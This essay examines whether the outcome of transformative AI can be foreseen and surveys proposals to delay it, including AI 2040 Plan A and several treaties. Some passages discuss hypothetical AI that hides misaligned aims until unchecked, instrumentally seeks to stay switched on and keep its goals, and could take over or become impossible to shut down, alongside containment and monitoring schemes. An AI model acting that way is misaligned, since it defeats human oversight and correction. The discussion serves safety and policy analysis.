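# Can the Outcome of Transformative AI Be Predicted in Advance, and Should Development Wait Until It Can?

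## What would it mean to know the outcome of transformative AI in advance?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. AI has not yet had an effect that large, but several companies are trying to build systems that might. People disagree about whether anyone can predict the consequences. Some want developers to hold back the most advanced systems until someone has predicted them. Others think such prediction is impossible, and disagree about whether that is a reason to continue, to stop, or to prepare for several possible futures.

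The comparison with the two revolutions comes from Holden Karnofsky, who used it in 2016 while at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Other writers have used the term more loosely. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) collected four definitions, found them all somewhat ambiguous, and divided transformative AI into levels. Their model for "narrowly transformative" AI is nuclear weapons, which changed war and diplomacy but left most of the economy unchanged. A model for plain "transformative" AI is electricity, which changed nearly every part of life. They reserve "radically transformative" for change on the scale of farming or the factory, which is the scale at issue in most arguments about delay. At every level they look for practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group would by then have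 the will, knowledge and resources to undo. For example, abolishing electricity today would probably kill a great many people, because hospitals and trade depend on it.

Superintelligence, by contrast, is defined by ability and means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. It remains hypothetical, and Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes that experts have no agreed technical threshold for its arrival. Either transformative AI or superintelligence could exist without the other. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think AI could remake society without matching human minds, and a superintelligence whose makers kept it switched off would not change society.

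Because transformative AI is defined by its effects, nobody can be sure that a system is transformative until those effects have occurred. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone concede this, and so write only of a system's *potential* for change. The definition also specifies how large the change must be, but not whether it must be good or bad. Someone in 1760 could have known exactly how much Britain would change over the next century without knowing whether life there would get better or worse.

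### When, what, how, and what then

A prediction about AI can concern at least four things, which people often confuse in public debate. The first is when transformative AI will arrive. The second is capability, meaning which tasks a system can do, how reliably and at what cost. The third is behaviour, meaning what a particular system does once people give it work and access, including when no one is checking. The fourth is the outcome, meaning what follows for people and society once such AI is in use. Forecasters have worked a good deal on arrival dates. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found that writers had also explored the futures that might follow, but that few had used rigorous methods.

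Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts in 2026 that AI able to do most office work, such as drafting, bookkeeping, scheduling and answering customers, will exist in 2029 and cost less than a clerk. She might still not know what effects it will have had by 2032.

She doesn't know what clerks will earn. If firms replace their clerks and the clerks find no other work, pay falls. If cheaper paperwork lets firms take on projects that still need people to visit sites, negotiate and answer for mistakes, demand for those people rises and their pay may rise with it. The same machine could lead to either outcome. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that entrepreneurs have in the past found new uses for labour freed by automation, but that a rapid change might not leave them time to do so.

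To know the outcome, someone would also have to know the politics, because much depends on who owns the systems, how governments tax the gains, and whether the people who lose out can organise. A ministry could use the same software to process benefit claims in a day or to read everybody's letters. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that surveillance technology already gave governments the means to suppress dissent in a lasting way, and that whether this happens depends more on political factors than on technological ones.

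Her forecast also doesn't settle whether the system will be safe. A system that can keep accounts perfectly also has the skill to falsify them, and a bookkeeping test won't show which it will do when it has the company's passwords and no supervisor. Even if wages, politics and safety each had only two possible outcomes, her correct forecast would be compatible with eight different futures.

Predicting a capability does little to help predict its effects. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident that the office system will arrive, and thinks wages are as likely to fall as not if it does. Her probability that the system arrives and wages fall is then 45 per cent. Certainty that the system will arrive would raise that figure only to 50 per cent. The remaining uncertainty is about how employers, voters and governments will respond, and studying the system further will reduce it only a little.

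### How much foresight would be enough?

People who ask for the outcome "to be known" can mean things of very different difficulty.

The most demanding kind of prediction is a detailed path in which one event leads to the next. For example, the system arrives, firms adopt it, unemployment rises and a government falls. Some published scenarios take this form, including *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project (reported in Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). Such a path can be a useful exercise, but it is usually unlikely to happen because every step has to come true. If a path has ten steps, each 90 per cent likely given the steps before it, the whole path is only about 35 per cent likely.

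A probability distribution over broad outcomes requires less detail. The forecaster sorts possible futures into a few large classes, such as shared prosperity, prosperity for a few, stagnation and catastrophe, and gives each a probability. She doesn't need to predict particular events, such as which government will fall. But her classes have to cover everything that might happen, and she needs some grounds for the probabilities. Those who believe in radical uncertainty, meaning that no one can list the possible outcomes or judge how likely they are, deny that she can meet either requirement.

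A bound is an even weaker claim, at least in content. It is the claim that the probability of a specified catastrophe, over a specified period, is below a stated figure. An engineer can certify a bridge for forty tonnes without knowing who will drive over it. Similarly, someone might have good reason to think that releasing a system carries less than a one-in-a-thousand risk of human extinction without having any view on how it would affect wages.

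A bound can be hard to establish even though it is less specific than an exact prediction. Bridge engineers can rely on tested steel and a long record of other bridges. A statistician relying on test results alone needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Developers can run a system through thousands of tests, so they can reasonably look for a bound on its behaviour under test conditions. But society can't repeat the transition to transformative AI 3,000 times, so a bound on the outcome would have to rest on some other argument, perhaps about physical limits or about safeguards that fail independently of one another.

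Anyone arguing for delay therefore has to specify which of these they require, and about what. If they require a detailed path, the delay would in practice be permanent, because probably nobody has had one for any major technology. If they require a distribution, they have to say whose, and how much probability on the bad classes is too much. If they require a bound, someone has to specify the catastrophe and the figure, and judge the evidence.

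A proposal from OpenAI shows why it matters which outcome is meant. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported it on 30 November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, argue for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, and for a rule that developers show sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. They would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and would first test monitorability, or how well people can monitor what a model is doing. Perplexity measures capability and monitorability concerns behaviour, so a developer could satisfy both without making the effects on wages and politics any more predictable. That is reasonable if the delay exists only to prevent a loss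 of human control, which is the worry Altman and Brockman stress, but someone who wants delay for fear of mass unemployment would need a different condition.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Part of the appeal of delay is the hope of learning a technology's effects while it is still easy to change. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people seldom have both the knowledge and the control they need to avoid a technology's harms. At the start they can change the technology, but they know too little about its social effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

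Technologies become hard to change through what Collingridge called entrenchment. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains that technologies come to depend on one another, so anyone who wants to change one has to change many. A country that has arranged its suburbs, shops and tax revenue around the car can't change the car alone. A firm that has dismissed its clerks and rewritten its procedures around an AI system would have a similar problem on a smaller scale.

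Collingridge's own example was the car. In 1908, he argued, people could easily have changed its design and use, but could not have predicted air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Records from the time support his account of what people worried about. Commercial Motor's *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts* (1905) reported the view that dust was the chief cause of feeling against cars. In Hansard (1908), the record of debates in the British Parliament, Harold Cox asks the responsible minister to consider banning from the public highway any motor vehicle capable of more than fifteen miles an hour on the level, because of dust and damage to the road surface. So a strict limit on what cars could do was proposed while it would still have been easy to impose, but its purpose was to address a nuisance that better roads would greatly reduce.

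The later history of lead fits the dilemma less neatly. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, describe how a chemist warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would linger in busy streets. General Motors, which wanted the additive to stop engine knock, replied that it had considered the question seriously but admitted it had no experimental data. By 1925, after less than two years of industrial production of the additive, about a dozen workers had died. That year Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would come on so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. He was right about both the harm and the entrenchment. The United States and Europe phased out leaded petrol 50 to 70 years later, and as late as 1980, according to Sutton, an official British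 report was still reassuring about lead from petrol.

In 1925, some people knew the danger of leaded gasoline, it was still easy to control, and an alcohol additive that worked equally well was available. But that knowledge did not shape the decision. Companies with a stake in the product supplied most of the research, and for decades almost nobody independent did any, so regulators learned very little from the passage of time alone. Henderson wanted no general sale until there was absolute proof of no danger to the public, a zero-risk standard that no fuel could meet. A much weaker standard would have been enough to stop a company with no data. Henderson is famous because he was right, and one correct warning can't show how often early warnings deserve belief.

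Collingridge responded to the dilemma by proposing that people stop relying on prediction and favour decisions whose mistakes they can find quickly and fix cheaply. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. The data centres behind the largest AI models fit that description fairly well, although a developer can withdraw a model much faster than an engineer can dismantle a power station.

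Croy thinks the answer still depends on prediction. Making a technology easy to correct costs money, and a developer who has no idea how frequent or severe the mistakes will be can't tell how much to spend. His better point is that foresight comes in degrees. Nobody in 1908 could say much about what the car would do to cities, but in 1990 people could say a fair amount about the electric car because they had lived with gasoline cars. People who can't predict a technology's detailed path early on may still be able to estimate a rough distribution of outcomes, or put a bound on one particular harm. How well they can do this for AI depends on how closely it resembles technologies they already know. The office system is a good deal like earlier automation, but a superintelligence would have no close precedent.

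The time between when we can know the outcome and when we can no longer change it may also be short. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that AI could spread faster than electricity did, because it builds on information technology that is already widespread. They leave open whether smaller transformations would come first and serve as a warning.

Some AI developers say that little time remains. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving" and that what people do over the next year will have great consequences (News, *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming*, 2026). He was responding to a claim that a mathematician at Anthropic, a rival developer, had used its Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) described the proof as still under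 scrutiny, while Outlook India reported only an improved bound on a related problem and called the hypothesis unsolved. Wang has a stake in the subject and may be wrong about the year. But OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, so developers are already deciding about delays without having agreed on what they would need to know to end one.

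People who agree that nobody can foresee the outcome of transformative AI still disagree about whether to proceed. Some would go ahead, arguing that if a technology's effects can be seen only in use, waiting for foresight amounts to an indefinite ban, and the way to learn is to build, watch and correct. This argument holds only if society can survive the mistakes and undo them. Others would hold back, arguing that if nobody can tell where a practically irreversible step leads, people should refuse it before taking it, while refusing is still easy. This argument holds only if waiting does less harm than the danger it averts would. If the wait is meant to last until the outcome can be foreseen, people must also learn something by waiting that they could not learn by going ahead.

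## Who proposes to hold AI back until its outcome can be foreseen?

Most of the best-known proposals for delaying advanced AI call for evidence that it will be safe. They don't call for a forecast of its effects on wages or daily life, and none requires a simulation of the future. They differ considerably in their release condition, meaning what someone must show before the delay ends, and several have none.

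### Slowing down without a test

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to set a deliberate pace for automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare in August that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed the letter. The request concerns speed, so a government could grant it without deciding what anyone must know before development speeds up again.

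Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on the same theme, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on 12 September. According to the news agency ANI, he called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate on how fast it advances, and for global cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. Evaluators inside a company can learn what a system can do and how it behaves under test, but not how it will affect clerks' pay.

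Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, had called for a firmer measure in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023). He wanted hard limits on the computation that anyone may use to train or run a neural network. An inspector can enforce such limits by counting operations, without predicting how the AI will behave. But Aguirre justifies the limits with a prediction, that superhuman general-purpose AI would probably be uncontrollable. He presents staying within them as a choice people can make now, and developers would then work on AI that people can understand and control.

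### AI 2040: Plan A

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a far more detailed plan, a 90-page scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its announcement post, *AI 2040*, calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the authors' view that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

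Thomas Larsen led the work, and Kokotajlo was one of his five co-authors. When they began, Larsen thought there was about a 50% chance that companies would fully automate AI research by 2030 if nobody intervened. Kokotajlo expects it sooner, with a median estimate of the end of 2028.

Little changes in the story until 2029, though Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 and AI dominates the 2028 election. Then a new president proposes a deal, and China accepts. China shares the American worries about losing control, and because it is behind, an enforced tie would suit it. Chip makers and the owners of large data centres declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of its AI chips. Meanwhile, everyone stops training new models, and devices installed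 in the data centres check that they have. Companies can still sell access to their existing models.

Research restarts in 2030 under four principles, which Hamamoto sets out:

- Developers go slowly enough to have high confidence in safety.
- They publish nearly everything about how they train their systems, though customers' conversations stay private.
- Other companies and countries get the chance to catch up.
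- Progress stays reversible, so it comes from bigger data centres more than from cleverer algorithms. An owner can switch off a data centre, but nobody can recall a leaked algorithm.

Under the last principle, China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival's army could most easily reach them. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own machines to stop the other from seizing them, so neither could use the new computing power to race faster than before.

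In the scenario, companies keep training better models and pause only in 2035, when AI matches the top human experts in every field. Real GDP grows by about 50 per cent in 2032 alone. Fees on computing power and robots fund a dividend for every American adult, which starts at $45,000 a year and reaches about $1 million by 2035. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Hamamoto quotes, seriously doubted that any realistic scenario includes a year of 50 per cent growth. If he is right, the treaty could still delay superintelligence, but the money meant to make mass unemployment bearable would be missing.

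According to the interview with Kokotajlo that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037. AI with that effect is already transformative, so the authors would delay superintelligence but not transformative AI, and would let the social upheaval happen without having foreseen it. Kokotajlo said in the interview that he found the social effects hard to predict, beyond massive disruption, some of it good and some bad, and a complete rebuilding of political factions.

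The scenario pauses AI at the level of top experts because its authors think people can contain such AI without having to trust it. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario but speaks for himself, explains the arrangement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The AIs work in guarded data centres whose connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything they do and report anything suspicious to human monitors. People keep attacking the system to find security holes. Alexander doesn't think these measures would contain a superintelligence.

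Inside these data centres, the AIs work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI's goals and behaviour to match what people want. They must also become trustworthy enough for people to rely on their research, and Alexander admits this leaves a bootstrapping problem.

Developers therefore need different evidence at different levels of capability. To build AI up to expert level, they must show that the containment works, and they can test much of this by trying to break it. To go beyond that level, they must show that the AI itself can be trusted. Kokotajlo thinks this is harder because failures can stay hidden. A clever system with bad aims might recognise those aims and conceal them until it no longer needed to.

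Each country regulates its own companies, and other countries can check what it is doing, but no world regulator decides when the evidence is good enough. Developers have to present a safety case, a written, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the story, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust the AIs in 2039, and regulators loosen the rules in 2040. People then hand more and more institutions over to the AIs, until they could no longer shut everything down even if they wanted to.

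Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the pause could continue indefinitely past 2040 if alignment remained unsolved. Alexander thinks that once people have trustworthy AIs, those AIs should have until 2100 if they need that long to be sure about superintelligence. Until people have such AIs, though, he would want results within a decade or two, because the treaty might fail, hidden chips might eventually be enough for a secret project, and better hardware might let a small laboratory train something dangerous.

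The condition doesn't amount to proof either. Eli Lifland, another of the authors, estimated what would follow if the United States attempted each of several plans from early 2029. He gave Plan A a 72 per cent chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI and a 42 per cent chance of a great future, compared with 25 and 10 per cent for a race at nearly full speed. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, which are judgements with no record of similar cases behind them. Still, his estimate leaves a 28 per cent chance of takeover under Plan A, and an engineer wouldn't certify a bridge with that chance of collapsing. The authors recommend Plan A because they think the alternatives are worse, but they consider the race most likely to happen, with odds between 25 and 50 per cent. Hamamoto reports odds of 3 to 15 per cent that Plan A will happen, and Rodriguez and Cox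 report 5 to 20 per cent.

They find an indefinite halt, which they call Plan S, the hardest alternative to dismiss, and they say it might be better than their own Plan A. They still prefer Plan A because they expect a halt to collapse within about a decade. Safety researchers would have only today's weaker models to study during the halt, so they would have learned less by the time the race resumed. The choice between the plans depends heavily on how much anyone can learn about a dangerous system by studying a weaker one, which is uncertain.

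### Testing a plan by writing the story

AI Futures Project wrote its scenario partly to find out whether its policy was coherent. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which the group published while still working on the scenario, argues that many AI policies fail when someone tries to describe a plausible course of events in which they help. The writer of such a scenario keeps asking what happens next, and also asks whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests given what the others are doing.

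Displaced workers have found new kinds of work after earlier waves of automation, so a government might plan to retrain people again. But if AI does all knowledge work, office workers would move into manual jobs or jobs where customers want a human being. Whoever writes the plan has to say how many such jobs there are, and how long automated researchers will take to solve robotics so that AI can fill the manual jobs too. "Beat China" has a similar problem. If the United States reaches transformative AI a year before China, somebody has to decide what it does with that year.

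The authors caught one of their own mistakes this way. They wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI that outperformed the best programmers. Then they noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for verifying it, and that much of this technology didn't exist. They revised an earlier part of the story to include a crash programme to develop it, which also became one of their priorities in the real world.

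The method tests whether a plan is coherent. The authors compare a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. A client would want to see one, but wouldn't award the contract just because it exists. The authors also admit that a story can follow only one path, and that it is hard to show within it which turns are doubtful. Writing a path out in detail can make it seem more likely than it is, an effect psychologists call the simulation heuristic.

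Plan A also makes an important exception to its own test. Alexander says that America is wise in the story "by narrative fiat", while its rivals follow their incentives. This is a reasonable way to show what a policy would do if a government adopted it, but it gives no reason to think that a government would. A sceptic would especially want to see the incentives of an American president worked through.

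Kokotajlo has since told Lawfare that he possibly regretted having nothing important happen before the deal with China, because he now thinks serious American regulation would make a deal more likely. In August the group offered some tentative rules for the United States alone. One would let companies automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier, which could be checked by date without a forecast. Another would set a maximum level of risk and have outside assessors enforce it, for which they would need a defensible way to estimate the risk.

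### Waiting for agreement that it is safe

A regulator working under Plan A could approve a system that many scientists still distrusted. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, is stricter. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The statement has 71,390 signatures, of which 5,000 come from the same petition on Ekō, another campaign site. It does not specify who would decide whether either condition had been met, and it sets no end date, so the prohibition would continue if scientists never agreed.

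The scientific condition requires scientists to agree on a prediction about the system and about how its makers will handle it, while the public condition requires only consent. Voters could consent with no idea what superintelligence would do to their jobs, or refuse because they feared for them. The statement's preamble mentions economic obsolescence and lost freedoms among the worries, but the scientific condition covers neither unless "safely" has a very wide meaning. Those worries would therefore affect the decision mostly through public consent.

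*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the institute's polling found 64 per cent agreement, against 5 per cent for the status quo. The poll question may have differed slightly from the statement. A comment below the forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) describes the 64 per cent as people who want no superhuman AI "until it is proven", and proof is a stricter standard than consensus. Either way, the poll shows support for caution but gives little indication of how much foresight the respondents would accept as enough.

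The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, proposes a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. People would keep the AI tools they already have. The halt would last until development can proceed without the risks the paper describes, including misuse, geopolitical instability, and extinction caused by misaligned AI.

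Meeting this condition requires predicting more of the outcome than whether a machine is controllable. A perfectly obedient superintelligence could still frighten a rival government into attacking the country that owned it. Ruling out geopolitical instability would therefore require judging how governments will react, which no laboratory test of the machine can settle. Taken literally, "without these risks" would also mean zero risk, a standard much like the absolute proof that Yandell Henderson wanted for leaded petrol. MIRI elsewhere says only that AI development must be able to proceed "safely", which is easier to satisfy, and warns that the halt could still last decades because the field is immature and large neural networks are so opaque.

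*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, comes closest to requiring prediction in the ordinary sense. They would prohibit the development of superintelligence for twenty years. During that time, developers of other advanced AI would need good grounds for saying that a system lacks certain dangerous abilities before using it. A company that couldn't reliably limit what its system could do would not be allowed to run it. This requires only a narrow prediction of capability, since a developer could rule out the listed abilities without knowing everything else the system can do.

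### The long reflection

The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have written about a much longer wait, which Ord describes in *The Precipice* (2020) as a "long reflection". Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters. Then people would take time to work out what sort of future is best, and avoid irreversible steps until they had made progress on that question.

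The idea calls for moral knowledge as well as foresight. Even if people knew exactly what life would be like in 2200 with and without superintelligence, they might still disagree about which to choose. Moral knowledge alone wouldn't be enough either, because they would need to know roughly which actions lead to which futures. Nobody has the job of declaring the reflection complete. Ord offers it as an aim for humanity, not as a rule for licensing AI, so it would be unfair to count him among those who say companies must wait for its conclusions.

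| Proposal | What someone must show | Who judges | If nobody ever shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's essay | No fixed condition; the aim is a deliberate pace | Governments and companies, with outside evaluators in Amodei's version | Does not arise |
| *Close the Gates* | No fixed condition; computation stays below a ceiling | Whoever enforces the ceiling | The ceiling stays |
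| Plan A | High confidence in safety, first from containment and then from alignment | National regulators, open to checks by other countries | The pause can continue |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Scientific consensus on safety and control, plus public support | Not named | The prohibition continues |
| MIRI's treaty | That development can proceed without catastrophic risks | A coalition led by the United States and China would run the halt | The halt continues, perhaps for decades |
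| *A Narrow Path* | That a system lacks listed dangerous abilities | Regulators | The developer may not run the system |
| Long reflection | Progress on which future is best | Humanity at large | People go on avoiding irreversible steps |

### Does anyone ask for a simulation first?

These proposals usually require evidence of safety, described as confidence, consensus or the absence of a dangerous ability. None of them requires anyone to simulate society's future before the delay ends. Some researchers do want to test AI systems in simulated worlds, but their aim is to learn how the system behaves, which is a narrower question than how everyone else will be affected.

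The AI Futures Project comes closest to proposing this. Besides writing scenarios, it runs a tabletop exercise, a rough simulation of society in which each participant takes a role and pursues that role's goals. The group values the exercise because players who follow their own incentives tend to produce a more believable story than a single writer would. It wants people to use such methods on policies before a government adopts them, but it does not say that AI companies must wait until an exercise has revealed the outcome. That requirement would be hard to reconcile with the group's own recommended plan, whose social effects Kokotajlo finds hard to predict.

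Someone who wants the outcome simulated first therefore asks for much more than the Future of Life Institute or MIRI does, and can't cite the signatures on the *Statement on Superintelligence* as support. A signatory might think forecasting the economy of 2050 is hopeless and still want scientists to agree that a machine is controllable before anyone builds it.

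## Can the behaviour of a system smarter than its makers be known before release?

Under the stricter proposals for delay, nobody could release a superintelligence until someone had judged how it would behave. A regulator reading a safety case would be judging the behaviour of a machine that reasons better than she does. Some writers think nobody could do this reliably, however long the delay lasted.

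Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, ran into this difficulty when he tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes the rejection letter from the editor John Campbell: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't give a character thoughts that the author is unable to have.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) applied the same idea to history. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads first. Vinge expected that machines able to run such trials even faster would open a gap between themselves and people as wide as the one between people and animals, and that people would then have to discard their models of the future. He wrote that he would be surprised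 if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge's argument is an analogy, and it does not rule out all prediction. He predicted that competition would drive people to build smarter-than-human machines even if governments banned them, and that nobody would manage to keep one confined.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wanted something firmer. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a proof by contradiction, which runs as follows:

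1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions, by doing whatever she predicts the machine would do.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions as the machine is as smart as the machine.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

Chess shows why the makers of a smarter system may be unable to predict exactly what it will do. IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as it did by making the same moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they could not always have predicted its moves.

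Yampolskiy claims only that nobody can predict a superintelligence's specific actions precisely and consistently, even if they know its final goals. He accepts that people can do better than chance, and someone who predicted 99 actions out of 100 correctly would not refute him.

A person can also predict a system's behaviour without being as smart as the system. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says that programmers give up the ability to predict their program's moves "without machine aid", but with machine aid, prediction can be easy. Someone who barely knows the rules of chess could predict Deep Blue's move, and play it herself, by giving a second copy the same position and computing time. AI developers always have a copy of their own system, so they can find out how it responds to any situation they can think of and reproduce. But they can't list in advance all the situations it will meet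 after release, and they may not want to test for a dangerous response by running the system.

### Predicting the result without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, agrees with Vinge about a smarter system's moves but thinks the result can be easier to predict. In his essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict a single turn but can confidently predict that they will arrive. His prediction would have been the same if the friend had lived elsewhere and taken completely different roads.

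Arbital, a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, develops the idea with an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and a weak player, who can't tell which is best, gives each a 5 per cent chance. RandomBlue picks its move at random using those same probabilities. The player's forecast of the next move is therefore identical for both programs, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to do much better against RandomBlue. A move that surprises her is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, she has probably overlooked something good about it. She can predict the result better than her move probabilities alone would allow because she believes that Deep Blue is trying to win and is good at it.

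This kind of prediction requires knowing the program's goal and trusting that the program can achieve it. Yudkowsky makes the same two assumptions about Kasparov, but only at chess. Deep Blue's programmers could make them because they had written the goal into the program. Developers of today's large models mostly train a neural network on examples and rewards instead, and then have to infer from its behaviour what goals it has learned.

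Even if we correctly predict that a system will achieve its goal, we may not know what else it will do along the way. Someone whose friend is driving him to the airport can know that he will get there without knowing whether his friend will run a red light. Yampolskiy points out that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. If someone asked a superintelligence to end a disease, a regulator would mostly want to know about the side effects.

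The philosopher Nick Bostrom was an early critic of Vinge's pessimism. In a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three ways to make more useful predictions.

One way to predict the behaviour of a system smarter than its makers is through its design. If programmers can give a system a particular goal, then people can predict that it will pursue that goal, and do so more effectively the more intelligent it is. The programmers would have to express what they want, get that goal into the system, and keep it there while the system learns or improves itself, which requires having solved much of the alignment problem.

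Inheritance is another basis for prediction. If engineers made a digital mind by copying a particular human brain in great detail, the copy might keep that person's motives, and those who knew the person could predict something about the copy. This would work only if the motives survived both the copying and any later boost to the copy's intelligence, and Bostrom warns that either could corrupt them. A language model has learned from what people wrote, but it isn't a copy of any of them, so inheritance gives much weaker grounds for predicting what it will do.

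The last way to predict such a system's behaviour is to look for intermediate goals that serve very different final goals. Whether a machine's final goal is to prove theorems or make paper clips, it will usually do better if it stays switched on, keeps its present goals and acquires resources. Arbital compares this to an engineer who finds superconducting cables in an alien machine and can guess that they carry power efficiently without knowing what the power is for. The prediction depends on the system pursuing goals over time and reasoning well enough to see what would help. It also leaves out the details, because a superintelligence might find useful means that no human has thought of. A regulator who relied on this method alone would mostly find reasons to refuse a release.

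Some predictions about an AI system don't depend on its goals. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested using the laws of physics to rule out possible futures. However intelligent a machine is, it shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry. Ruling out such outcomes can help set bounds on what a system might do, but many catastrophes are physically possible.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

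Yampolskiy also appeals to a 1953 result by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice. Rice proved that if a yes-or-no question is about what programs do, rather than how they are written, and the answer differs from program to program, then no single procedure can answer it correctly for every program.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever send a certain message. If one existed, it could also be used to find out whether any program will ever finish running. Someone could wrap the program in a new one that first runs the original, with its output blocked, and then sends the message. The new program would send the message only if the original finished, so checking the new program would reveal whether the original finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

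This rules out a test that correctly classifies every AI as safe or unsafe. A regulator could instead use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and refuse to license any system that gets that result. She would turn away some safe systems but never approve an unsafe one, provided the checker's definition of "safe" was right.

Developers can help by writing programs that are easy to prove things about, such as seL4, the small core of an operating system. Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), recalls that an American military research programme put seL4 and other verified components into real machines, including a crewed helicopter, where they held up under sustained attack from testers. She adds that the effort needed for such proofs has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system.

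Rice's theorem doesn't directly apply to a large neural network, because the network computes each answer in a fixed number of calculations and so always finishes. Its behaviour is still hard to know in advance because it has so many possible inputs. If a model reads text in pieces drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> possible prompts that are only ten pieces long, so nobody can try them all. A proof would have to cover them together, and developers train their networks to perform well, not to make such proofs easy.

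Problems that are solvable in principle can still take too long to solve. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports ongoing work that classifies even simplified forms of self-verification as NP-complete. No known method for solving all NP-complete problems stays fast as the problems get bigger. This limit concerns the worst case, and engineers often solve particular NP-complete problems, so self-verification may become impractical for large systems but is not ruled out.

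### Proving that an action is safe

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a way to get proofs without having to understand the whole of a powerful AI. Under this approach, the AI doesn't act on the world directly. Its outputs must first pass a three-part check, which one of the co-authors summarises in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model describes mathematically what would happen if the output were carried out. A safety specification sets out which results are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the output meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof that other people can inspect.

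Suppose an AI that helps run an electricity grid proposes shutting down a generator. The world model describes how power would flow afterwards, and the specification might require the chance of a blackout in the next hour to stay below one in a million. If the verifier can prove that the shutdown meets this requirement, the generator shuts down. Otherwise, a simpler controller takes over. The operators wouldn't have to know why the AI proposed the shutdown or what other goals it might have.

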